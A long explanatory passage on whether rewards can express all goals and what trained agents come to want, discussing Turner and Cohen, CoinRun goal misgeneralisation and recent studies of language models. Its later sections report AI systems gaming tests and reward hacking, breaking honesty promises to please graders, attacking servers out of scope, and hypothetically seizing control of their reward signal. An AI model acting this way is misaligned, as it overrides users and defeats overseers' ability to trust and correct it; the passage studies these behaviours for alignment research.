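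A reward that depends on the full history still can't express every attitude to risk. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that wants a high average total but dislikes variance. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses another 0 or 1 to add to it. Its score is the average total minus four times the variance. If it always chooses 1, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of the number it received, the total is always 1, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1.

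Bowling and colleagues say that adding information to the state overcomes the problem in this example. Once the state includes the first amount, a reward can favour the opposite choice and so produce the right behaviour here. But no reward expresses the agent's preferences as a whole, because they violate independence. The agent gives a score of 0 to getting nothing for certain and a score of 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 to an even chance of 1 or nothing, so it would turn down a free lottery ticket with those odds. Under independence, an agent that prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0 must also prefer the ticket to nothing.

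Human attitudes to risk can also violate independence. Many people prefer a certain million pounds to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Within each pair, the options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is one million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The rest of the choice is the same in both pairs, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of one million too. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite this puzzle, the Allais paradox, to show that independence excludes some risk-sensitive goals. Basing reward on the full history might help if the person's real concern is regret, because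 ending up with nothing after refusing a certain million is a different history from merely ending up with nothing, but it doesn't help if the person cares about the odds themselves.

Cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people judge gambles, allows for this by distorting the probabilities, typically treating rare events as more likely than they are. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent with such a goal only needs to track its current state, the time and its total reward so far, but that its best policy may have to be random.

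A simplified agent shows why. It treats a probability p as if it were √p, and it values a gamble by adding up, for each point it might win, the distorted chance of winning at least that many. A certain point is worth 1. A one-in-16 chance of 4 points is worth 4 × √(1/16), which is also 1. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it has a 17-in-32 chance of at least one point and a 1-in-32 chance of all four, so the toss is worth

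√(17/32) + 3 × √(1/32) ≈ 1.26

The agent strictly prefers tossing a coin to decide between two options over choosing either one directly. No reward can reproduce this preference, whatever the state records, because the expected reward of the toss is the average of the two options' expected rewards and so can't exceed both.

### What could have happened

The parents might also tell the robot that it must always be *able* to get back to its charger, whether or not it goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, because they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the whole transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action.

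They prove in their theorem about modal tasks that, for any modal reward and any single environment, some ordinary reward puts all policies in the same order as the modal reward does. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". The second part is true almost by definition, since they call a modal reward vacuous when one ordinary reward works everywhere. It is more interesting that the charger task, which people could care about, isn't vacuous.

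Suppose the robot starts in the hall, enters either the study or the kitchen, and stays there. In one house only the study door locks behind it, and in another only the kitchen door does. The parents want the robot to choose the kitchen in the first house and the study in the second. If the robot never tries the door again, its record for each room is the same in both houses. A reward that depends only on the record therefore can't rank the kitchen above the study in the first house and below it in the second.

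In either house, the owner could list the rooms from which the robot can't get back and penalise it for entering them. Skalse and Abate think this is unsatisfactory, because the owner needs detailed knowledge of the house, and the point of reinforcement learning is to act in environments that nobody has described in advance. Their complaint about rewards is reasonable, but a robot with a map has much less trouble, since it can look for a route back before it goes through a door, using the same search it uses to plan journeys. A reward that depended on the map as well as the record could express the task too.

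Skalse and Abate also give a reason for wanting modal goals. A robot trained in a simulation to avoid dangerous states may still end up in one if the simulation understates the danger. A robot that avoids states from which it could *quickly reach* danger has some margin for error.

### Options left unranked

Completeness requires a judgement about every pair of options. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan question whether all goals allow this. They mention values such as happiness and justice, and ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

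Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose the parents can't decide whether their daughter should spend Saturdays at a swimming lesson or with her grandmother. If they were indifferent, a small bonus, such as a free ice cream at the pool, would make them choose swimming. If they can't compare the two, the ice cream may not change anything, even though they would prefer swimming with ice cream to swimming without it.

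No single reward can represent this. It gives each Saturday a number, so either one scores higher or they tie. If they tie, adding anything for the ice cream puts swimming ahead. The usual solution, according to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), is to use a *set* of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. One function might give the visit 10 and swimming 4, while another gives the visit 3 and swimming 8. If the ice cream adds 1 to swimming in both, the visit still scores higher in the first and swimming in the second.

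Even this solution has a problem. Suppose someone can't compare apples with oranges, and a coin toss will either gain her four apples and lose her one orange, or gain her four oranges and lose her one apple. She doesn't prefer either result to keeping what she has. But the toss gains her an average of one and a half of each, so it scores higher than not tossing, both on a function that counts only apples and on one that counts only oranges. She would therefore prefer the toss even though she prefers neither of its possible results. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, the principle forbidding this conflicts with independence, and suggests giving up independence.

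Engineers' other ways of specifying goals can't express incomplete preferences either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them, including reward machines and temporal logic. The researchers found several that can each express tasks the others can't, and suspect that the most expressive are too hard to optimise in general. But they count something as a specification only if, for any two policies, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equal, so none of the 17 can represent an agent that leaves some policies unranked.

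In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) respond to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan from the study of evolution. They argue that completeness fails for the ultimate goal of living things, which is to persist and reproduce. Grass and grasshoppers succeed in different niches, and no single scale ranks their ways of life. This seems right as a description of evolution but weak as an argument about preferences, because neither the grass nor the grasshopper has to choose which to be.

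Hamidi and Deacon's argument about independence is stronger. An animal's needs have lethal limits, so they treat a need as a condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below a set level has a goal with the same structure as that of the parents at bedtime. Its best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, with even odds. They accept that having several needs isn't enough to rule out a reward, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number. It is also hard to tell from an animal's behaviour whether it has a limit on risk or just a strong aversion to dying, which an ordinary reward could express.

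### Trades that leave an agent worse off

The standard argument that rational agents can't have preferences like these is the money pump. The simplest case is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it has C, it will pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C. It then has C again and less money. The argument is meant to apply even to agents that know in advance which trades are coming. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson examines whether it can establish all of expected utility theory.

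Agents with incomplete preferences seem vulnerable to something similar. Suppose a robot shares the parents' preferences about Saturdays and has a booking for swimming with ice cream. Someone offers to swap it for the visit to the grandmother. The robot has no preference between them, so it may accept. It may then accept an offer to swap the visit for swimming without ice cream, in which case it has lost the ice cream and gained nothing in return.

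Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, pointed out that the robot can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping swimming with ice cream for the visit, it would refuse to swap the visit for swimming without ice cream. It never has to act against its preferences to follow this rule, because it has no preference between the visit and either kind of swimming. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since turned this into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

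If Gustafsson's argument for completeness fails, his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity lose a premise, because they rely on completeness. Thornley also objects more broadly to the claim in AI safety that "coherence theorems" prove that agents must maximise expected utility or else choose strategies that are worse than others available to them. He argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show that capable agents will satisfy its axioms. Thornley adds that money-pump arguments need further assumptions, which might be false.

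A robot following Thornley's rule still has incomplete preferences, even though after the first trade it behaves like a robot that likes the visit at least as much as swimming with ice cream. Had it started with the visit, it might have swapped it for swimming without ice cream, as if it liked the visit no better than that. Its apparent ranking depends on which offers came first. A reward over full histories could fit everything the robot does, as it could for any behaviour, but it would add a ranking of Saturdays that the robot doesn't have. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) lists incomplete preferences as a challenge for utility models of what people want.

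A different objection, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* roughly makes, is that an agent can't choose unless its preferences are complete. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the similar defence that "people, in the end, make choices", but lists Aumann, Bewley and Mandler among those who deny that rationality requires completeness. Their position is stronger, because a robot that can't rank the two Saturdays can still choose whichever comes first in the alphabet without coming to prefer it.

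Thornley's rule does not help agents that rank everything but violate independence. Suppose that at bedtime the robot plans to toss a coin, then stay still on heads or read the story on tails. It accepts a tenth of a room of extra dirt to change its plan for heads from staying still to vacuuming. The coin lands heads. If the robot now considers only what lies ahead, vacuuming would break the limit on sleep, so it accepts another tenth of a room of dirt to change back. It ends up staying still, as it first planned, with a fifth of a room more dirt.

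The robot can avoid this by sticking to its plan. The limit applies to the average over the whole plan, including the story it would have read on tails, so the plan is still acceptable by the parents' standard after the coin lands. Some people will find it odd that a story nobody will hear affects the decision. They can reasonably reject the goal, but a robot that keeps to its plan loses nothing by its own standard.

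Strict priorities need no defence of this kind. Under the conditions of Shakerinava and colleagues, the same policy is best from every state, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to change its mind halfway through. It will sacrifice any amount of cleaning for a tiny gain in safety, which is extreme, but it gets what it wants most. The agent that subtracts four times the variance is much harder to defend, because it turns down a free ticket that could only have made it better off.

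### Irrational or merely inexpressible

Someone who uses these examples against the orthogonality thesis has to say whether a highly intelligent agent could have such preferences. They might answer that it could not, because the preferences are irrational in a way that would ruin the agent's planning. That may be true of circular preferences, but then the reason to exclude them is the money pump, or whatever else shows that they are irrational, and the lack of a suitable reward adds nothing to the argument.

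Even then, a preference being irrational doesn't necessarily make it impossible for an intelligent agent to hold. An exploitable agent may never meet anyone who offers the trades that would exploit it, and Bostrom's use of Parfit's man shows that he didn't require an intelligent agent's preferences to be rational.

If competent agents can have preferences that no reward can express, those agents are counterexamples to the claim that every goal an intelligent agent holds is a reward. Strict priorities are the clearest case. A robot could list its plans, discard all but the safest, and pick whichever of those cleans the most rooms. Like the planner that kept the languages apart, it could become more intelligent and still have the same goal.

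## Whether trained agents want what their reward expresses

The planner that kept the languages apart got its goal from a programmer. Most capable AI systems get whatever goals they have from training, much of which uses reward. If training always made an agent want exactly what its reward expresses, it could never produce a goal that no reward expresses. The researchers Alex Turner and Michael Cohen deny, for opposite reasons, that training works this way. Turner thinks reward shapes an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal. Cohen thinks very capable agents will want the reward signal itself, whatever the designer meant it to express.

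### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Suppose the parents' robot begins training equally likely to speak Welsh or English in the kitchen. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, make an action more or less likely depending on the reward that follows it. In a very simple version, the robot stores a number θ for the kitchen and speaks Welsh there with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Each time it speaks Welsh and gets a reward r, the training program makes this change:

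θ ← θ + α × r × (1 − p)

Here α controls the size of the steps. At the start, θ is 0 and p is 0.5. If α and r are both 1, the first rewarded word of Welsh raises p to about 0.62, and the second raises it to about 0.71.

The reward r enters the calculation only as a multiplier. The trained robot contains θ, which now favours Welsh, but it needn't represent r. If the parents stop giving rewards, the robot keeps speaking Welsh in the kitchen.

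Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) discusses this kind of training and argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Such a robot would rather stay silent all evening and score highly than speak the right languages and score nothing.

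His main example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", more likely to recur. Those thoughts are about pizza and friends, and receiving reward doesn't by itself create thoughts about reward. If the person had been thinking "this will be so rewarding", the brain would have strengthened that thought instead, and enough evenings like that might turn them into a reward optimiser.

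Turner also argues that a reward function isn't a utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas he sees rewards as a reinforcement schedule that a trainer uses to build up ways of thinking. This is compatible with Bowling and colleagues' result, which is about how the numbers in a reward function rank policies, because Turner's claim is about how a network changes when a training program uses those numbers to update it. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but that isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. He has since corrected it and now describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations.

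Some textbook theorems seem to count against Turner's view, since they guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest expected return. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly raises its estimates for states that lead to high-value ones. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, this method would eventually produce an agent that travelled there to take it. Turner replies that real-world agents don't meet the conditions of such theorems. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and one that never tries the drug is never reinforced for taking it.

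Training that selects agents for collecting a lot of reward may not select agents that want reward, though some people object that it should. Turner points out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

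Suppose an agent already cares about putting rubbish away and then discovers the button that delivers its reward. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and tidy less. That would be bad by its present standards, so it has a reason not to press it.

Turner's reply about selection shows that "training selects for reward" doesn't imply "the agent wants reward", but it doesn't show that reward optimisers are unlikely. Their likelihood depends on what an agent tends to be thinking when the reward arrives. Turner concedes that if an agent trains on many different tasks, thoughts about reward may get reinforced on all of them, while thoughts about mazes or sonnets get reinforced only on some. He also says that he hasn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model may have been trained on a lot of text about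 rewards and graders before it receives any reward, so the thoughts that Turner considers unlikely in a rubbish-collecting robot may already be available to it.

### Agents that aim at the signal

Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue for the opposing view in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* by imagining a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

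The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The reward could equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera records, which is the proximal model. The two numbers have always matched, so both models fit everything the agent has experienced. It could find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the paper and not the box. An agent that maximises reward would conclude that it should control what the camera records, and its best plan would be to make sure nobody could ever interfere with the number.

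The argument depends on five assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information that would settle the question.
3. It doesn't start out treating the distal model as vastly more likely than the proximal one.
4. The experiment is cheap.
5. The agent has some way of gaining lasting control over the signal, against human resistance if necessary.

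Cohen doesn't think these hold for every agent. A chess program would probably fail the third, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a model that includes the Earth, a computer and a simulated game. He has also designed an agent that breaks the second by assuming the worst about unfamiliar actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, study when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward and which design principles remove that reason.

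The parents' household could run into the same problem. Suppose the mother listens over a baby monitor and enters a score for each word. The robot's scores fit two hypotheses equally well: that it should speak the right language to the toddler, and that the monitor should pick up the right language. One night the robot plays a recording into the monitor and says something else to the toddler. If its score depends on the recording, a robot of the kind Cohen describes will focus more on what the monitor picks up than on what the toddler hears.

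Cohen replies to Turner by imagining an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. Nobody tells it what counts as success in each game, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. An agent that can learn its goal from an observation has a reason to ask whether controlling that observation would do just as well. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He considers evolution a poor comparison for training because evolution is slow and learns only from what actually happens. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training program with a good model of the world could test policies in imagined situations before they arise.

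If Cohen is right, the reward the parents express hardly affects what a capable robot wants. They could train one robot on a reward for Welsh everywhere, a second on a reward for English everywhere, and a third on the mother's history-dependent reward for one language in each room. Once capable enough, all three would have the same goal, a high number from the monitor. The Markov restriction wouldn't cause this convergence, since the third robot's reward depends on the past. The convergence also wouldn't extend to an agent like the planner, which never had a reward signal.

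If Turner is right, the fact that no reward expresses a goal doesn't show that no trained agent has it. This weakens the challenge to the orthogonality thesis, which relies on that inference. It also weakens Dung's argument for the thesis, which relies on the wide choice of rewards open to engineers. If rewards don't become goals, that choice doesn't guarantee a wide choice of goals.

Turner and Cohen agree on more than their slogans suggest. Cohen accepts that a chess program certain that reward comes from winning can fairly be said to "just want to win". Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is a reward maximiser by definition, though he doubts that real training approaches it. They disagree about general-purpose agents, especially about whether such an agent must keep learning from a signal what it is supposed to do. Cohen's argument is most convincing for a system that predicts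 its reward and uses the prediction to choose actions. The formula for θ doesn't force a network to become such a system, so whether the argument applies to trained networks is largely an empirical question.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

A trained agent that has no interest in the reward signal itself can still end up with a different goal from the one its reward expresses. Suppose the parents have found no Markov reward for their real wish, so they settle for one arrangement. The robot gets a reward of 1 for speaking Welsh in the kitchen or English in the nursery, and 0 otherwise. During training it always starts in the kitchen and alternates between the rooms, and it can remember the last language it spoke.

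The robot could earn every available point by following the *room rule*, which is to speak Welsh in the kitchen and English in the nursery. It could do equally well with the *change rule*, which is to open in Welsh and then always speak a different language from last time. The reward expresses the first rule. It fits the second only because of the order in which the robot visits the rooms. With K and N for the rooms and W and E for the languages, the rules compare as follows:

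| Situation | Room rule | Reward | Change rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, N, K, N | W, E, W, E | 4 | W, E, W, E | 4 |
| K, K, N, N | W, W, E, E | 4 | W, E, W, E | 2 |
| K, N, K, N, opening in English by mistake | E, E, W, E | 3 | E, W, E, W | 0 |

No amount of training on evenings like the first can distinguish the rules. A few evenings like the second would, because a robot that changed language on its second visit to the kitchen would lose a point.

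Mistakes can also make the two rules earn different rewards, and learning programs usually make some on purpose to find out whether another action earns more. After one mistake, the room rule recovers at once, while the change rule stays wrong until the next mistake. Suppose the robot says 20 words in an evening and makes a mistake on each with probability 5 per cent. The room rule then earns 19 points on average. The change rule is right at the nth word only if the number of mistakes so far is even, which has probability (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2, so it earns about 14 points on average. A training program that makes enough mistakes will therefore tend to favour the room rule.

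But suppose the two rooms look alike and the robot's camera confuses them one time in five. If the robot makes no other mistakes, the room rule now earns 16 points on average and the change rule still earns 20. If the robot also says the wrong word 1 per cent of the time, the change rule still earns more, about 18.1 points to 15.9. At 5 per cent, it earns less, about 14.0 points to 15.4. So training on a Markov reward can favour a rule that depends on the past, if the past is easier to observe than the present.

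In the bottom row of the table, the robot opens in English by mistake. The change rule then leads it to speak English in the kitchen and Welsh in the nursery all evening. This earns a reward of 0, even though the parents only wanted one language in each room. The room rule earns 3 points, but the toddler hears both languages in the kitchen. In this house, an agent that wants each word to differ from the last has the goal that no Markov reward on the rooms expresses, and it could have acquired that goal from a Markov reward meant to express something else.

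The robot might instead have learned only a habit. If its loudspeaker failed and nobody heard the last word, a robot with the goal would repeat itself, while one with the habit would change language anyway. Both would earn the same reward when trained in a house where the loudspeaker never fails.

### What game-playing agents learned

The standard experiments on this problem are several years old and use small networks that play simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to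 the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was Markov and expressed the goal of getting the coin, so it was not at fault.

Counting coins would not have revealed the problem clearly, because an agent running right often bumps into the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could easily explain the small difference.

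The agents might have learned to go right, or to head for the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The network also had a critic, a part that estimated how much reward to expect. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The designers' goal was the coin, but it isn't obvious whether we should say the agent's goal was to reach the wall, as the critic's estimates suggest, or to go right, as its actions suggest.

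An agent can also treat a means as an end. In another game, the same researchers rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Designers can also confuse means with ends when they write the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight confusion of this kind can sometimes make the policy with the highest reward the worst one by the designer's own standard.

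More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents were much more likely to go for the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. This variety makes the wrong rule lose reward during training, as the second row of the table does for the parents' robot.

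None of these games could have shown an agent acquiring a history-dependent goal, because Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which choose each action from the current input alone. Such a network could learn "go right" instead of "get the coin", but it could not learn "do something different from last time" unless the screen showed what it did last time.

### What language models pursue after reinforcement learning

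Reward-seeking is hard to detect in a language model. Whenever the grader (the program that scores the model's answers) rewards the behaviour the developers intended, a model that seeks reward gives the same answers as one that aims to do what the developers intended. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter, since it may guess that the question is a test. When researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a task in which the grader favoured one style of code and the user another, the model treated the contrast as a test and chose the user's style.

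In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model doesn't care about the grader, swapping the documents shouldn't make it more willing to do whatever the grader supposedly rewards.

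They applied the method to two snapshots of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, taken during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The early snapshot broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 24 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Each percentage comes from about 300 trials.

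When Højmark and colleagues gave models invented beliefs about the coding styles that different people and graders preferred, sensitivity to the grader tended to rise during training across 14 coding evaluations, while results for pairs without a grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. So the late snapshot had not simply become more suggestible. Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, meaning to get reward by cheating, such as by gaming the tests that check its code. On tasks outside that training, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

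This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model care more about what its grader rewards. It counts against confidently predicting that trained agents won't think about reward, though Turner made an exception for language models. It supports only part of Cohen's argument, because the late snapshot broke promises in order to please a grader but didn't try to take control of the scores. The trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the snapshots were not the finished model that people used.

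Developers also try to give models goals directly, but later rewards can work against those goals. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, suggest that this could be one reason models have recently broken rules they knew. They cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents did so even though they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

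Khursheed and colleagues wrote short constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family as gpt-oss-120b. The rules included never gaming an evaluation, preferring six specific cheeses and favouring America. They taught the rules with invented documents, then with example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether the answers followed the constitution. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American company, which the original model rarely did.

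The researchers then trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect on held-out tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. In the original gpt-oss-20b, the rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent on one such set, but only slightly on two other sets of tasks. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, although they had a rule against it. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating.

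Some of the earlier teaching survived. On written tasks unlike the coding ones, the models with a constitution still cheated less than the original model. Their preference for America often weakened. The latest reward may therefore not give a trained model a single goal. The model may act on the constitution in one setting and on the reward for cheating in another, much as Turner would expect if rewards strengthen particular actions in particular situations.

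### What behaviour can show about a final goal

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains why the evidence doesn't single out one theory of what trained AIs want. Some people expect them to want reward, others expect a patchwork of context-specific habits, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each group can point out that an AI with the motivation they predict would behave in ways that training rewards. For example, an AI with a long-term goal might do well in training because it expects to pursue that goal later.

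The post defines a motivation as a pattern in the AI that pushes the AI towards actions expected to lead to a certain result. Redwood Research uses the word to predict behaviour and doesn't claim that anything inside the AI is structured like a motivation. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that AIs which behave almost identically in training can behave very differently afterwards, depending on what motivated them. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motivations.

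Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that reward is a simple goal and that an AI which wants it needs no extra reasoning about why it should perform well. The post argues that these advantages also make related goals plausible. For instance, an AI might care about being the version that its developers keep, which would usually lead it to earn a high reward.

Experiments can still rule out particular rival explanations of an agent's goal. The permeable wall ruled out the idea that the CoinRun agents' actions were aimed at the wall, and the invented documents showed that o3's promises depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In each case the researchers found a situation where two possible goals would lead to different actions, as moving the rat's water or the toddler's bed does.

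It's much harder to show that a goal is final. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. A further experiment might distinguish them by teaching the model that graders will still score its answers but nobody will ever use the scores. A model that values approval in itself should keep seeking it, while one that seeks approval to avoid being modified should stop. Even then, a model that stopped might have been seeking approval for any number of other reasons, and one that suspected a test might keep seeking it anyway.

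The reasons that models give are useful but not decisive evidence of what they want. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 snapshots reasoned explicitly about graders in only 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, yet they took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics. The models with a constitution argued that their rules didn't apply in 92 per cent of cases before giving a harmful answer, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. The constitution seems to have had more effect on what the models said about breaking the rules than on whether they broke them.

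A test for goals may also find only the kinds of goals it allows for. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path is if the agent is pursuing one of a list of rewards with how probable it is if the agent is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. Both results are sensible, but every reward on the list was Markov, giving 1 for being in a certain square and 0 elsewhere. An agent that wanted never to make the same move twice in a row might seem to be following an arbitrary rule, since no reward on the list expresses its goal.

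### Expressible and inexpressible goals after training

Training doesn't reliably give an agent the goal that its reward expresses. The CoinRun reward expressed its goal exactly, but the agents learned to go right instead. That failure was fairly easy to fix, because after moving a few coins, agents that just went right lost reward. A designer who knows which wrong goal to expect can often fix the problem in the same way.

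This remedy doesn't work as well against an agent that wants whatever the grader rewards. However much the designer varies the tasks, the agent will try to find out what the grader rewards in each one, and if it succeeds it loses no reward. Højmark and colleagues make this point about reward-seeking models in general, and it applies to history-dependent rewards as much as to Markov ones. A more expressive kind of reward would help designers who can't otherwise express what they want, but it wouldn't ensure that the agent wants the same thing.

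An agent with some memory could nevertheless acquire a goal, such as the change rule, that no Markov reward on its surroundings expresses. This could happen if its training environment did not distinguish the change rule from the rewarded one and its learning method happened to pick up the change rule more easily. Both conditions are plausible, though none of these experiments tested the possibility directly. The result would be an accident, so parents who wanted one language in each room would be unwise to reward one arrangement and hope that the robot learned the change rule instead.

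They could do better by using the mother's notebook, or by describing their wish in documents and examples before giving any reward. Khursheed and colleagues taught their models to prefer certain cheeses in roughly this way. Their result shows that a developer can teach a preference without relying on reward alone. It doesn't show that the method works for goals that no Markov reward can express, because a Markov reward can express a preference for cheeses. The models' preference for America weakened, which is a reminder that later rewards can undo such teaching.

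Trained agents may also hold preferences that no reward can express, even one that depends on the full history. If Turner is right that rewards build up ways of thinking piece by piece, the pieces need not add up to a preference with a utility function. A trained agent might leave some options unranked or put a strict limit on one kind of risk, even though all its training rewards came from an ordinary reward function.

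If Cohen is right, very capable agents that meet his assumptions will have none of these goals, and they won't have most of the expressible ones either. Speaking Welsh everywhere is a very easy goal to express, but a robot trained to do it would end up as interested in the baby monitor as a robot trained to keep to one language in each room.

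## How much memory a history-dependent goal demands of an agent

The parents' robot can track their wish with a one-word note, but other goals depend on much more of the past. Bowling and colleagues warn that a reward based on the complete history may be too much for a bounded agent to compute. It may also be too much for a bounded observer, so having the mother keep the notebook doesn't avoid the problem. A full record of the past removes the limit on Markov reward only for agents with enough memory for what their goal requires.

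### Keeping a record and storing a rule

Suppose a robot can make 10 different observations and take 4 different actions. Each step is then one of 40 observation-action pairs, so there are 40⁵⁰, or about 10⁸⁰, possible histories of 50 steps. That is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no robot could store a list of all these histories.

The robot can remember the evening it has actually had without storing the list, though. Recording which of the 40 pairs occurred at each step takes about 5.3 bits, so a record of 50 steps takes about 266 bits, roughly the size of a 40-character text message. At one step per second, the record grows by about 21 megabytes a year, and a one-terabyte disk would last for nearly 48,000 years. A robot that saved a one-megabyte photograph every second would fill the same disk in less than two weeks, so the memory needed depends heavily on how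 much the robot observes.

The rule that turns a history into a number can take far more memory to store than the record of the history. A rule about feeding the cat exactly once fits in a sentence, but a rule without any pattern would need 10⁸⁰ separate entries to cover evenings of 50 steps.

### What a finite memory can track

A robot with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ internal states. If two histories leave it in the same state, it will treat them alike from then on. It therefore sorts all possible histories, however long, into at most 2ᵇ classes.

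Reward machines have the same limit. In the main example in *Reward Machines*, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in one state until the robot has the coffee, then moves to a second state, in which reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. Two states and an end state are enough because the robot's route to the coffee doesn't affect what it should do next.

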